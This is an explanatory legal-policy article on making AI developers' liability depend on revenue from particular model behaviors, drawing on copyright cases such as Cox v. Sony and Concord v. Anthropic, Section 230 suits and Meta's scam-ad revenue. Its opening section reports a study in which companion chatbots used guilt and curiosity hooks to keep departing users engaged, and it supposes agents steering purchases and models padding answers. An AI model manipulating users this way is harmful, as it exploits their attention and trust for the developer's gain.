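# Tying AI developer accountability to the revenue earned from specific model behaviors

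## Where revenue can enter the rules on AI harm

Revenue-linked accountability makes an AI developer's legal exposure depend on the money it earns from a particular model behavior. A model behavior is a recognizable way a model acts or something it can do, such as flattering users, reproducing song lyrics or making sexual images of real people. In one version, a court would treat profit from the behavior as a reason to hold the developer liable. Other versions would make the developer hand over the profit, or would base its fines and safety duties on the amount.

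Few people have proposed tying AI developers' accountability to the revenue they earn from specific model behaviors, and most of them are academics. Courts and regulators have tried versions of this idea in copyright, securities, competition and platform law, so much of the evidence on how it might work for AI comes from those fields.

Companion chatbots, the apps that play a friend, partner or confidant, show why tying accountability to revenue appeals to people. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six popular companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, play the user, chatting for four exchanges and then saying it was leaving. Across 1,200 farewells, the apps replied with a manipulative tactic 37% of the time. Some replies played on guilt ("You're leaving already?"), and others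 hinted at something the user hadn't seen yet, such as a selfie. In experiments with 3,300 US adults, such replies raised engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed mostly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment.

The apps in the study earn money mainly from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, so a user who stays longer is worth more to them. But the study measured engagement (time, messages, words), not revenue. How far that engagement can be converted into a dollar figure depends on how the developer charges.

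### How AI developers earn money

OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists four sources of revenue for the company: consumer subscriptions, enterprise offerings, usage-based access for software developers, and advertising. Fees on purchases made by AI agents are a possible fifth source.

A subscription is the hardest of these to connect with a behavior because the customer pays one price for everything the model does. Someone who enjoys the model's flattery pays the same as someone who only wants help with spreadsheets. To learn what the flattery earns, the developer would have to know which customers would have cancelled, or never signed up, without it. The exception is a behavior sold as a separate add-on, which has its own price and sales record.

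Business customers more often pay by usage, which developers usually measure in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reported that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, took in $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026, roughly 80% of it from enterprise customers paying usage-based fees. A token bill shows how much text the model processed, but almost nothing about whether that text was honest, flattering or dangerous.

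Response length is the one model behavior that token billing measures. A model that pads its answers earns the developer more per request, at least until the customer notices. But Anthropic's customers can often cut their usage or leave with little notice, and the company promotes its models as economical. Anthropic reported in its stock-market filing that customers' cost per task is about 40% lower with Claude Opus 5.5 than with Opus 5, according to Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*. A behavior that raises the bill for one task may therefore lower the developer's revenue over a year. Rijo also found that enterprise users who don't write code spend under $75 a month on average. Such usage data can separate one type of work from another, but it is far from enough to calculate the revenue from a single model behavior.

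Advertising revenue is easier to trace to a specific model behavior. OpenAI launched ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, and by October more than 100,000 advertisers in 83 countries were using them, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. When ads pay for a chat, each extra minute gives the company a chance to show another ad. Three of the companion apps that De Freitas and colleagues studied (PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai) carried ads. If one of these apps shows an ad two minutes after the user tried to leave, the company should have a record of the goodbye, the ad and what the advertiser paid.

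A fee on each purchase would tie revenue most directly to a specific model behavior. In late 2025 OpenAI announced Instant Checkout, a shopping feature in ChatGPT that charged merchants 4% of each transaction. *Visa thinks it’s a great idea for AI agents to shop* (Ortutay and Sweet, 2026) reported that merchants found the fee expensive, few adopted the feature, and OpenAI retired it in March 2026. If an agent on those terms steered a user from $100 headphones to a $150 pair, the fee would rise from $4 to $6, so the steering would earn OpenAI $2.

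OpenAI currently takes no such fee on purchases made through ChatGPT Wallet, the payment system for agents it launched in November 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a security check before every purchase, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, adds that each approval creates a record of what the user allowed the agent to buy. If OpenAI ever takes a cut, those records would make its earnings from agents' purchases unusually easy to trace, although someone would still have to show which purchases the agent had improperly influenced.

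In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies with consumer chatbots to explain, among other things, how they "monetize user engagement." The recipients included OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Character Technologies, which makes Character.ai. The FTC used its power to conduct broad studies, so the orders are not accusations of lawbreaking (FTC, 2025).

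### How a court decides who pays, and how much

Most legal claims over harm are based on fault. In a negligence claim, the victim must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that the failure caused the harm. In a claim against a companion app's developer, the victim might have to show that a careful developer would have tested the app's farewell messages on vulnerable users and that this developer did not.

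Under strict liability, a defendant pays for harm caused by its activity or product, however careful it was. US courts apply a version of this rule to defective products, though for alleged design defects they often weigh risks against benefits, which closely resembles a negligence test. It therefore matters whether a chatbot counts as a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit over an AI companion, the court treated the app as a product and allowed a products liability claim, as the legal scholar Ayelet Gordon-Tapiero explains in TechRadar's *‘Regulation by litigation is often overlooked as a regulatory tool’*.

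Sometimes the direct wrongdoer is someone other than the developer, such as a user who asks an image model for a copy of a protected cartoon character and then sells prints of it. Vicarious liability makes one party legally responsible for another's wrong, as an employer can be for an employee's. In copyright law, it requires the power to stop the wrong and a direct financial benefit from it. Contributory liability covers those who help someone else commit a wrong, and in US copyright law it has required intent since March 2026.

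All of these rules determine whether a defendant must pay, but not how much. Under harm-based liability, the usual approach, the wrongdoer pays what the victims lost, while under gain-based liability it pays what it gained, regardless of their losses. The main doctrine behind the gain-based approach is unjust enrichment, the principle that a person must give back a benefit unjustly obtained at another's expense. A court order to hand over the profits of a wrong is called disgorgement.

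A company can owe very different amounts under the two approaches. Suppose a companion app's farewell messages bring in $2 million that the company would not otherwise have earned, and the longer chats cost $500,000 to run, for a gain of $1.5 million. If the messages did $10 million in harm to users, the company would owe $10 million under a harm-based rule and $1.5 million under a gain-based rule. If they did $300,000 in harm, it would owe five times as much under the gain-based rule as under the harm-based one.

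### Three places for revenue

First, revenue can be a ground of liability, meaning that a company's profit from a behavior helps determine whether it is liable at all. For example, many companion apps host characters that users have built. If such a character unlawfully pressures people into staying, a court could hold the company responsible because it sells ads during the extra minutes and could have switched the character off. Lawyers call the inquiry into profit a financial-benefit test, and courts usually combine it with a test of control or knowledge.

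Revenue can also determine how much the company pays. A court could find the company liable for some other reason, such as deceiving users with the farewell messages, and then order it to give up what the messages earned.

Finally, revenue can determine when a penalty or safety duty applies, or how large it is. A legislature could require an outside audit once a company earns more than a set amount from messages that discourage users from leaving, or it could fine the company a percentage of that revenue. Neither requires a victim to sue, and a safety duty can apply before anyone is harmed.

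These uses of revenue require very different evidence. When revenue is a ground for liability, a court may only need to know that the company earned something from the behavior and that the connection was direct enough. Disgorgement requires a specific sum, but the court calculates it afterwards, with access to the company's records and expert witnesses on both sides. A trigger is the most demanding use, because the company must be able to calculate the figure in advance, and regularly, to know which rules apply to it.

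### Revenue from a behavior and revenue in total

Attributable revenue is the part of a firm's revenue that it would not have earned without a given model behavior. Attributable gain is that revenue minus the extra costs of earning it. Neither figure appears in a firm's accounts, and both are usually far smaller than its total revenue.

OpenAI's figures illustrate the gap between a developer's total revenue and the revenue from one model behavior. At the end of November 2026, the company was earning about $50 billion a year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Its finance chief said in EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) that advertising was running at $2 billion a year before the holidays and $3 billion after the Cyber Monday spike. These annualized rates scale up a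 recent stretch of sales to twelve months, so a shopping holiday inflates them. Even so, advertising makes up only about 4 to 6% of the total. The revenue attributable to any one behavior would be smaller still, because most of the ads would have run without that behavior.

Only some of a developer's costs count against the gain. According to Kahn, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026 on serving tokens to its customers and another $9.7 billion on computing for research and future models. The definition above subtracts the cost of running a longer conversation from the gain from that conversation, but not the cost of developing next year's model, because the company would have spent that money anyway.

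Attributable revenue can be negative. In their last experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that the manipulative farewells also made people more inclined to quit the app and speak badly of it, especially when the messages were needy or coercive. An app could sell more ads in the short term but later lose the subscriber, so a rule based on attributable revenue might impose no charge even if users had suffered real harm.

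Using total revenue avoids these problems, which is probably why most AI laws that mention revenue use it. For example, the EU's AI Act caps fines at a share of worldwide turnover, and California's law on the most advanced models reserves its heavier duties for developers above an annual revenue threshold. But total revenue doesn't show how much a particular behavior earned. A fine of 1% of total revenue would cost OpenAI about $500 million even if the conduct had earned it nothing.

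### Who wants a closer link, and who would charge for harm

In *Unjust Enrichment by Algorithm* (2023), the legal scholars Ayelet Gordon-Tapiero and Yotam Kaplan argue for taking the profit out of harmful behavior: "As long as misconduct is profitable, it will persist." They were writing about social media, where the most divisive posts can also sell the most advertising. Gordon-Tapiero has since extended the argument to AI companions, telling TechRadar that the same financial incentives seem to drive the design of both.

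Their other reason is practical. The harm from a recommendation algorithm can be huge yet nearly impossible to measure or attribute to one company, and they argue that profits are much easier to measure. That is plausible for an ad shown next to a harmful video, but much less so for a chatbot funded by flat monthly subscriptions, where the company itself may not know how much revenue comes from a particular behavior.

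Many economists of law would rather base a firm's payments on the harm it causes than on its revenue. A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, the best-known defenders of this general view, argue that a firm facing the full cost of the harm has reason to prevent it whenever prevention is cheaper. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed strict liability for AI, backed by punitive damages, with payments tied to the harm and the risk a developer creates.

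Some AI laws in Utah and California appear to let a court take the money a business received through a violation, or award a victim what the wrongdoer gained. If so, courts in those states can already use revenue from a behavior to set how much a business owes, once they have found a violation on other grounds. It is less certain whether any enacted AI law makes a developer liable because a behavior earned it money.

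## The financial-benefit test: liability for conduct a firm profits from

Vicarious copyright liability is probably the closest thing in current US law to a rule that holds an AI developer responsible for a model behavior because the developer earns money from it. A company can be liable if it has control over the infringement and a direct financial benefit from it, even if it doesn't know about the infringement.

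### Someone else has to infringe

A vicarious claim needs a direct infringer other than the defendant. At a stall selling bootleg records, the stallholder is the direct infringer. When a user asks a chatbot for song lyrics and the model writes them out, it is much less clear whether the user or the developer made the copy. Ben Anderson, in a note on secondary liability for AI platforms, thinks developers probably lack the volition that courts require of a direct infringer, which would leave the user. Anthropic made a similar argument against a group of music publishers in an April 2026 motion, saying that users, not Anthropic, cause any lyrics in Claude's output, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026). This argument helps against a claim of direct infringement, but if users make the copies, a copyright owner has the first element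 of a vicarious claim.

Some early AI lawsuits tried to avoid the question. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, authors alleged that every output of Meta's LLaMA models was an infringing derivative work, so anyone who used the models would infringe. The court rejected the theory, and Anderson recounts that artists who tried it against Stability AI met similar skepticism. Plaintiffs therefore have to find users who actually received copies, which has been surprisingly hard.

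This test requires a wrongdoer other than the developer, which limits its use against other AI harms. If a companion app's own model writes a manipulative farewell, nobody else has committed a wrong, so a court would have to find the developer directly liable. The test fits better when a person uses an image model to make sexual pictures of a classmate, although a court would first have to extend copyright's version of vicarious liability to that kind of wrong.

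### The power to stop it

Courts still explain the rule with a comparison from *Shapiro, Bernstein & Co. v. H. L. Green Co.*, a 1963 appeals decision about bootleg records. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit repeated the comparison in *Sony Music Entertainment v. Cox Communications, Incorporated* (2024). A landlord who charges a fixed rent for a house and doesn't supervise the tenant isn't liable if the tenant infringes copyrights there. A dance hall owner can be liable when a band plays popular songs without permission, because the owner controls the premises, hires the band and gains customers from the performance. The defendant in *Shapiro* was a department store whose record counter belonged to an outside concessionaire. The store had enough control because it kept the ultimate right to supervise the concessionaire and its staff.

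In 2001 an appeals court applied the same reasoning to Napster, the music-sharing service. The songs moved directly between users' computers, but Napster ran the index that users searched, so it could look for infringing files and block the people sharing them.

A chatbot that runs on its developer's servers is at least as easy to supervise as Napster was. The developer receives every prompt, generates every answer, and can filter both or close an account. Once someone downloads a model to their own computer, the developer can do none of this. Anderson expects the developers of open models to argue that they supplied a finished product, like a video recorder, and have no continuing power over its users. If courts agree, companies that monitor their models will be exposed to liability under the control element, while those that release them without further oversight will not. Anderson recognizes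 that a continuing relationship with users lets a developer ship improvements but may also make it liable for what those users do.

### What counts as a direct benefit

The department store in *Shapiro* took a percentage of every record sale, bootleg or legitimate, so it earned money directly from each infringing sale. Later cases were harder because the defendants profited less directly.

*Fonovisa v. Cherry Auction* (1996) concerned a swap meet where vendors sold counterfeit recordings. The operator took no commission, but it collected money for admission, parking and food. The appeals court held that this could be a direct financial benefit, because the cheap recordings were a "draw" for customers. Napster's interest was even less direct. Pirated music attracted users, and the company's future revenue depended on having more of them.

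*Ellison v. Robertson* (2004) showed the limits of the draw theory. America Online (AOL) gave its subscribers access to an online forum where someone had posted infringing copies. Forums in general made AOL more attractive, but the court found no direct benefit because there was no evidence that anyone had subscribed for the infringing material or cancelled when AOL blocked it. A draw doesn't have to be the main reason people pay, but the infringement must have some causal link to the money.

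*Perfect 10 v. Giganews* (2017) made that link harder to prove. Perfect 10, a publisher of adult images, sued Giganews, which sold access to Usenet, an old network of discussion groups full of copied files. Perfect 10 had evidence that pirated material in general attracted subscribers, but the appeals court required evidence that Perfect 10's own images had done so, and there was none.

This may be the most important of these cases for a large AI model. A model trained on much of the internet can reproduce bits of many works, but few people would pay for it to get any one owner's work. Even if infringing output as a whole sold a lot of subscriptions, a thousand copyright owners could each be unable to prove that their own works were a draw.

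Congress seems to have had a looser test in mind when it passed the Copyright Act of 1976. In *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, law professor Tyler Ochoa (2026) quotes a House committee report on infringing performances. The report said that to be liable, a proprietor had to expect to make money from the venue, but the benefit from the infringement itself could be "either direct or indirect." That wording isn't in the statute, however, which doesn't mention vicarious liability.

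Saving money is another kind of financial benefit, though it has had less attention. A dance hall might save money by hiring bands that pay no royalties and so charge less. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae* (2025), filed in the Cox litigation, lists this saving as a possible direct benefit. By analogy, a publisher could argue that an AI developer saves license fees when its model gives out lyrics without permission. The analogy is imperfect because the dance hall saves through the band's infringement, whereas the developer would save through its own failure to buy a license.

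### The same test in the DMCA

Congress wrote a financial-benefit test into the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, which protects online services from copyright damages if they meet certain conditions. Under section 512(c)(1)(B), a service that hosts users' material loses this protection if it has the right and ability to control infringing activity and receives "a financial benefit directly attributable to" that activity.

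These are nearly the same two elements as in vicarious liability, but courts interpret control more narrowly here. The DMCA requires a host to remove infringing material once the host learns of it. If the ability to delete a file counted as control, every host able to comply with that requirement would have control. Courts therefore require "something more" than the power to remove or block material, as Ochoa explains.

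The consequences differ too. A host that fails the DMCA test loses its protection, but the copyright owner still has to prove that the host is liable.

Under the Senate report on the DMCA, a set-up fee and flat periodic payments charged to infringing and innocent users alike would not ordinarily count as a direct benefit. They could count "where the value of the service lies in providing access to infringing material." The Fourth Circuit relied on both passages in the Cox case.

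AI developers probably can't count on this protection for what their models write, because it covers material that users post, and lyrics a model generates are hard to describe that way. But the Senate's view of flat fees still matters to developers because it has become part of the general law on vicarious liability.

### Cox v. Sony, in two parts

Cox Communications sells internet access to about 6 million homes and businesses. Record companies and music publishers, led by Sony, hired MarkMonitor to look for people sharing their songs. Over roughly two years, MarkMonitor sent Cox 163,148 notices about infringement by Cox subscribers. In that time, Cox cut off 32 subscribers for violating its acceptable use rules and more than 600,000 for not paying their bills. In an internal message about a repeat offender, someone at Cox predicted that he would probably do it again but proposed giving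 him another chance because he "pays 317.63 a month."

A jury found Cox liable for both vicarious and contributory infringement of 10,017 works and awarded $1 billion. The appellate courts then treated the two theories separately.

The Fourth Circuit reversed the vicarious liability verdict in February 2024. Cox's subscribers paid a flat monthly fee whatever they did online, so Cox would have received the same money if they had all stopped infringing. The trial judge had thought it enough that Cox kept known infringers as subscribers to continue collecting their fees. The appeals court disagreed because this showed only that Cox profited from selling internet access, not from infringement. The court found no direct benefit, so it did not decide whether Cox could control its subscribers.

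The court's response to Sony's other evidence shows how demanding the draw test has become. About 13% of the traffic on Cox's network was peer-to-peer file sharing, and over 99% of that was infringing. Households with 20 or more infringement notices also paid more per month, on average, than those with one or two. Sony argued that people were buying faster connections to pirate music. The court required evidence that infringement caused the higher revenue, and Sony had shown only a correlation. Fast connections are also useful for legal streaming and video games, and Sony's expert did not claim to know why any customer had chosen a more expensive plan. There was also no evidence that people chose Cox over its competitors because it was lenient about infringement.

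Sony asked the Supreme Court to review this ruling. According to SCOTUSblog's *Sony Music Entertainment v. Cox Communications, Inc*, it asked whether commercial gain from the wider enterprise is enough or the gain must come from the infringement itself. The Department of Justice advised the justices to leave the ruling alone, saying that the appeals courts all applied the same benefit requirement. It compared Cox to a landlord who keeps a tenant to avoid losing money.

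The brief also argues that in a typical vicarious liability case, the infringer works for the defendant, as a band works for a dance hall, whereas Cox's infringers were its customers. By this reasoning, a hall might not be liable for audience members who record the show on their phones, even if it is liable for the band it hires. AI developers might want to use this argument, since people who prompt a chatbot are also customers. But Napster's infringers were its users, and the court there held that the music companies would probably win.

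The Supreme Court declined Sony's petition on June 30, 2025. That left the Fourth Circuit's decision in place without endorsing it.

The U.S. Supreme Court did take Cox's petition, which concerned contributory liability, and ruled unanimously for Cox on March 25, 2026, in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). Seven justices joined an opinion holding that a service provider is contributorily liable only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A copyright owner can show this intent only by proving that the provider actively encouraged infringement or sold a service tailored to infringement, meaning one with no substantial lawful use. Knowing that some customers infringe is not enough. According to Ochoa, the opinion seems to discard a standard based on knowledge and material contribution that appeals courts had used for more than 50 years.

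A general-purpose AI model has substantial lawful uses, so a developer that doesn't encourage copying now has a strong defense to contributory claims. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers* (2026) notes that the ruling could apply to AI companies facing claims over what their users generate. Vicarious liability requires neither intent nor knowledge, so in theory it should have become more attractive to copyright owners. But the majority wrote that it was "loath to expand" secondary copyright liability beyond its precedents, and Ochoa thinks the opinion may help defendants in vicarious cases too.

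### Paid for every prompt: Concord v. Anthropic

The best test so far of whether an AI developer profits directly from infringing output is the lawsuit that Concord, Universal and other music publishers filed against Anthropic in October 2023. They alleged that Anthropic had trained Claude on the lyrics of about 500 songs and that Claude reproduced those lyrics for users.

Judge Eumi Lee first ruled on the vicarious claim in March 2025. She accepted the allegation of a direct financial benefit because customers paid Anthropic for each prompt and each output. But she dismissed the claim because the publishers had not identified any infringement by users, as the law firm Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* explains. The publishers appeared to acknowledge at a hearing that they or their investigators had written at least some of the prompts that produced lyrics.

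The publishers amended their complaint, and in October 2025 the claim survived a motion to dismiss. In its *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) noted that Anthropic contested only the financial benefit, mainly to preserve the point for later review. Lee rejected Anthropic's argument for two reasons. First, the publishers had alleged that Anthropic earned money on each request for their lyrics and again on each output copying them. Second, Lee found it plausible that the lyrics drew customers, because Claude would be less popular without the large body of training text that included them.

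The payment argument is stronger. Anthropic's position, as the publishers described it, resembles that of the department store that took a percentage of every record sale. The draw argument is hard to reconcile with the earlier cases. Claude would be worse without its training text, but lyrics are a small part of that text, and these publishers' lyrics are a smaller part still. Lee cited *Giganews* and found its requirement met, but at this stage a judge has to take the plaintiff's factual allegations as true. At trial, the publishers would have needed to show that customers came to Claude for their songs. Their payment allegation concerned the API, which bills software developers by usage. It does not show that Anthropic earns more when a subscriber on a flat monthly plan asks for the same lyrics.

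The publishers dropped this claim before trial. Concord Music Group's *Publishers' Notice of Voluntary Dismissal of Counts II and III with Prejudice* (2026), filed on April 20, withdrew both the contributory and the vicarious claims with prejudice, meaning the publishers could not bring them again. They gave no reason. Anthropic had declined to agree to the withdrawal and had itself asked for judgment on both claims.

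Four days later Lee told the publishers that a notice was the wrong procedure for dropping only some of their claims. In its *Order Regarding Temporary Stay of Related Actions*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) gave the two sides until May 15 to agree on a withdrawal. If they couldn't, the publishers were to ask permission to amend their complaint. The order also covered a second lawsuit the same publishers had filed in January 2026. That lawsuit's vicarious claim was worded nearly the same way, so Lee told the parties to discuss dropping it too.

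She later approved the dismissal of the vicarious claim in the second case, according to the music-industry site AI Musicpreneur. The dismissal was without prejudice, so the publishers may be able to revive the claim.

AI Musicpreneur attributes the retreat to the Supreme Court's decision in *Cox*. That explains the contributory claim well, but it is a weaker explanation for the vicarious claim, which *Cox* did not address. The publishers may have lacked evidence of infringing users. The second lawsuit covers more than 20,000 songs and seeks over $3 billion. Yet Anthropic told the court in August 2026 that the complaint "lacks even a single example of any allegedly infringing output," according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal in music publishers' $3B lyrics suit* (2026). In early November, Lee dismissed claims against Anthropic and its chief executive in that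 case but allowed the publishers to try again, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*.

The first lawsuit continues over direct infringement and fair use. At a hearing in late October, Lee complained that she couldn't get clear answers about the categories of output at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. Dropping the vicarious claim could hurt the publishers. If the court agrees with Anthropic that users cause the lyrics to appear, the publishers will have no claim left in that case that holds Anthropic liable for what those users do.

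### No draw and no control: Nazemian v. NVIDIA

Three authors suing the chipmaker NVIDIA had less success with their vicarious claim. NVIDIA had trained its own language models and also gave customers scripts for downloading and preparing The Pile, a large collection of training text that included pirated books. The alleged infringers were NVIDIA's customers, who copied the books when they downloaded the data.

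Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Fails to Escape Authors' AI Class Action Copyright Claims* (2026) reported that Judge Jon Tigar dismissed the vicarious claim against NVIDIA without prejudice on May 5, 2026. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation*, the plaintiffs failed on both control and benefit. They showed that NVIDIA controlled its own scripts, but not that it could stop customers from obtaining or using the books. They also offered no facts to suggest that access to The Pile drew customers to NVIDIA.

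The contributory claim, which was based on NVIDIA's conduct, survived even though *Cox* had made such claims much harder only six weeks earlier. Tigar looked at the scripts, which the authors said had no purpose except to speed up infringement, and found that NVIDIA could have both encouraged infringement and supplied a service tailored to it. The claim based on NVIDIA's earnings did not go forward.

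The two AI cases seem to conflict partly because their facts differ. Claude runs on servers that Anthropic controls, and API customers pay for each use. NVIDIA provided scripts that customers ran themselves, and the authors who sued could not connect the scripts to any particular sale.

### Two tests outside copyright

Other financial-benefit tests combine the same elements differently. The US trafficking statute, 18 U.S.C. 1595, lets victims sue anyone who "knowingly benefits, financially or by receiving anything of value" from taking part in a venture. The defendant must have known, or had reason to know, that the venture engaged in trafficking.

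In *G.G. v. Salesforce* (2023), a federal appeals court applied this test to a software company. Traffickers had advertised a 13-year-old girl on Backpage, a classified-ads site. Salesforce had sold Backpage customized software for managing its customers and, according to the complaint, had helped it grow even as evidence mounted that the site was a hub for trafficking. The court allowed the lawsuit to proceed and held that Section 230, which shields online services from liability for other people's content, did not protect Salesforce at that stage.

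Backpage's payments to Salesforce for its software were enough of a benefit. The girl did not have to show that Salesforce earned anything from the ads about her, or even knew about her. This test is much easier to meet than the one Sony faced. Under a rule like this, Cox's monthly fees might well have counted as a benefit, and the dispute would have been over whether Cox took part in a venture and what it should have known.

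The trafficking test therefore relies on knowledge and participation to identify blameworthy companies, and its financial-benefit requirement is easy to meet. Under an AI version, a developer might be liable if it kept working closely with a business customer after learning that the customer was using its model for fraud. It wouldn't matter whether the customer paid by the token or by the month, or matter much how profitable the fraud was, so the test would tie liability only weakly to revenue.

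The European Parliament proposed another variation in October 2020, in a resolution asking the European Commission for a law on civil liability for AI. The Parliament's draft would have made the operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable for harm. It defined a "frontend operator" as someone who exercises some control over a risk connected with the system and benefits from its operation. Vicarious copyright liability also requires control and benefit, but under the draft any benefit from running the system would be enough. A hospital using an AI tool to read scans would presumably qualify, even if it made no money from the scan the tool misread.

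The draft defined a "backend operator" as someone who continuously defined the technology's features and supplied data and essential support. This definition fits the developer of a hosted model fairly well, but it did not mention benefit. So the best-known proposal to write benefit into AI liability would have used it mostly to identify the businesses deploying AI. The Commission didn't adopt the Parliament's scheme. It proposed a different AI liability directive in 2022 and abandoned that in 2025.

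### The same lyrics under two price plans

Suppose a chatbot provides the full lyrics of a song whenever someone asks, and a typical song takes 400 tokens. Software companies pay the developer $10 per million output tokens, and consumers subscribe for $20 a month with unlimited use. Each month, the software companies' users get a million copies of lyrics, and the subscribers get another million.

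The metered copies bring in 0.4 cents each, or $4,000 a month. The subscribers' copies bring in no extra fee. But suppose 10,000 subscribers would cancel if the chatbot stopped giving out lyrics. Then the same behavior earns $200,000 a month from subscriptions, 50 times as much as from metered copies.

A court following the *Concord* rulings could easily find that the $4,000 is a direct benefit. To show that the $200,000 is one too, a publisher would need evidence of why people subscribe, which Sony lacked. Under *Giganews*, it would also have to show that its own songs drew subscribers. If ten publishers owned equal shares of the music, each might have to detect a $20,000 effect in the revenue of a service that sells many other things.

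The revenue attributable to the lyrics could also be well under $4,000. If the model refused to give them, the customer would still pay for the prompt and the few words of the refusal, and might spend the rest of the money on another request. A publisher can use metered billing to show that a sale occurred, but not to prove how much the behavior earned.

One can reasonably defend treating the plans differently. A developer paid by the token earns more from every additional copy, while one paid by the month has to cover the computing cost of each copy and earns nothing extra. Unless the lyrics win or keep customers, the flat-fee developer would be better off if people stopped asking for them, so its incentives are like the landlord's. The draw test is supposed to catch the exceptions, and in principle it uses the right criterion, which is whether the company would have earned the money without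 the infringement.

Still, the test's result has little to do with blame. The Fourth Circuit found no direct financial benefit even though a Cox employee kept a likely repeat infringer as a customer for his monthly payment. A developer that worked hard to block lyrics but charged by the token could be vicariously liable when its filter failed, because the rule doesn't require knowledge or carelessness. Defenders of vicarious liability would answer that it was never meant to depend on blame. An employer pays for a careful hiring decision that goes wrong because it runs the business, takes the profits and can act to prevent the next accident. That is a good reason for liability without fault, but it supports a test based on the size of the company's stake. In the example, the price plan makes the smaller stake much easier to prove, and the developer can change that plan.

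The test works better when a service is built around one behavior. Napster had barely any revenue, but people came to it for pirated music. If courts extended the test to sexual images of real people, an app that made only those images could not escape the test by charging a flat fee, because the images would be the whole value of the service. A general-purpose assistant that made the same images on request, for the same monthly price, could probably escape it.

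## Lawsuits over platforms' revenue from harmful content

Congress passed Section 230 in 1996 to protect online services from lawsuits that treat them as the "publisher or speaker" of someone else's content. Most people who sue a service over what its users post have to overcome this protection, but copyright owners don't, because the statute doesn't affect intellectual property law.

The Ninth Circuit is the federal appeals court that covers California, so it hears many cases against large platforms. It applies the protection when the defendant provides or uses an online service, the lawsuit treats the defendant as a publisher or speaker, and the content comes from someone else. The statute counts anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of content as a source of it, so a company that helps write a post can lose its protection even if a user wrote the rest.

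Plaintiffs can try to get around Section 230's second condition, that the claim treats the platform as a publisher, by suing over the money. Challenges to hosting a post, recommending it or leaving it up usually fail because these are publishing decisions. But businesses that aren't publishers, such as banks, also take payments. If a plaintiff can persuade a judge that the wrong lies in taking or sharing the money, Section 230 may not apply.

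### Gonzalez v. Google

ISIS gunmen killed Nohemi Gonzalez, a 23-year-old American student, in Paris in November 2015. Her family sued Google under the Anti-Terrorism Act, which lets American victims of international terrorism sue the people who commit it and those who knowingly give them substantial help. Most of the family's claims were about YouTube hosting and recommending ISIS videos, but in one they alleged that Google, which shares advertising revenue with some of the people who post videos, had paid accounts linked to ISIS.

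In 2021 the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred the family's claims against Google about hosting and recommendations, but not the one about revenue sharing. That claim concerned Google's alleged payments to ISIS, which Google could have stopped without changing any videos.

The claim failed anyway. To hold Google liable for committing terrorism itself, the family had to show that Google's payments appeared intended to intimidate civilians or influence a government. The judges thought the family had described a company motivated by money. The family could instead show that Google had substantially helped ISIS, but they didn't specify in their complaint how much Google had paid.

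The Supreme Court decided *Gonzalez v. Google* in May 2023 alongside *Twitter v. Taamneh*, a similar lawsuit over an ISIS attack on an Istanbul nightclub. In *Taamneh*, the justices held unanimously that the platforms' offering ISIS the same services as everyone else and failing to remove its accounts did not amount to aiding the attack. They gave the revenue-sharing allegation little weight because, based on the complaint, Google might have approved only one video and paid $50. In *Gonzalez*, they declined to rule on Section 230 because the family seemed to have little or no claim left after *Taamneh*, and sent the case back. The family hadn't asked them to review the lower court's ruling on revenue sharing.

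The Supreme Court vacated the Ninth Circuit's judgment, so the revenue-sharing ruling is no longer binding, though a judge relied on its reasoning as recently as 2025. The ruling also concerned money that a platform allegedly paid to wrongdoers, whereas in most later lawsuits the wrongdoers pay the platform.

### What Meta's figures measure

The biggest group of these lawsuits concerns scam ads on Facebook and Instagram, which Meta owns. Much of the evidence comes from internal Meta documents that Reuters described in articles from November 2025 onward, collected in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. News stories and court papers sometimes mix up the figures, which cover different things.

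| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| $7 billion a year | Revenue from "higher risk" scam ads, the ones with clear signs of fraud |
| $16 billion, or 10.1% of 2024 revenue | Projected revenue from ads for scams, illegal gambling and banned goods together |
| Over $3 billion, or about 19% of 2024 revenue from China | Revenue from Chinese advertisers' scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content |
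| 0.15% of total revenue, or about $135 million in the first half of 2025 | The most that the team vetting suspicious advertisers could cost Meta, including mistaken blocks of honest ads |
| Up to $1 billion | The penalties Meta expected over scam ads |

Meta uses the term "violating revenue" internally for income from any ad that breaks its rules, including ads for sexual services and dubious health products. The $7 billion is only part of this income, but Santa Clara County, which sued Meta in May 2026, applies the term to that figure, and several news reports have repeated this.

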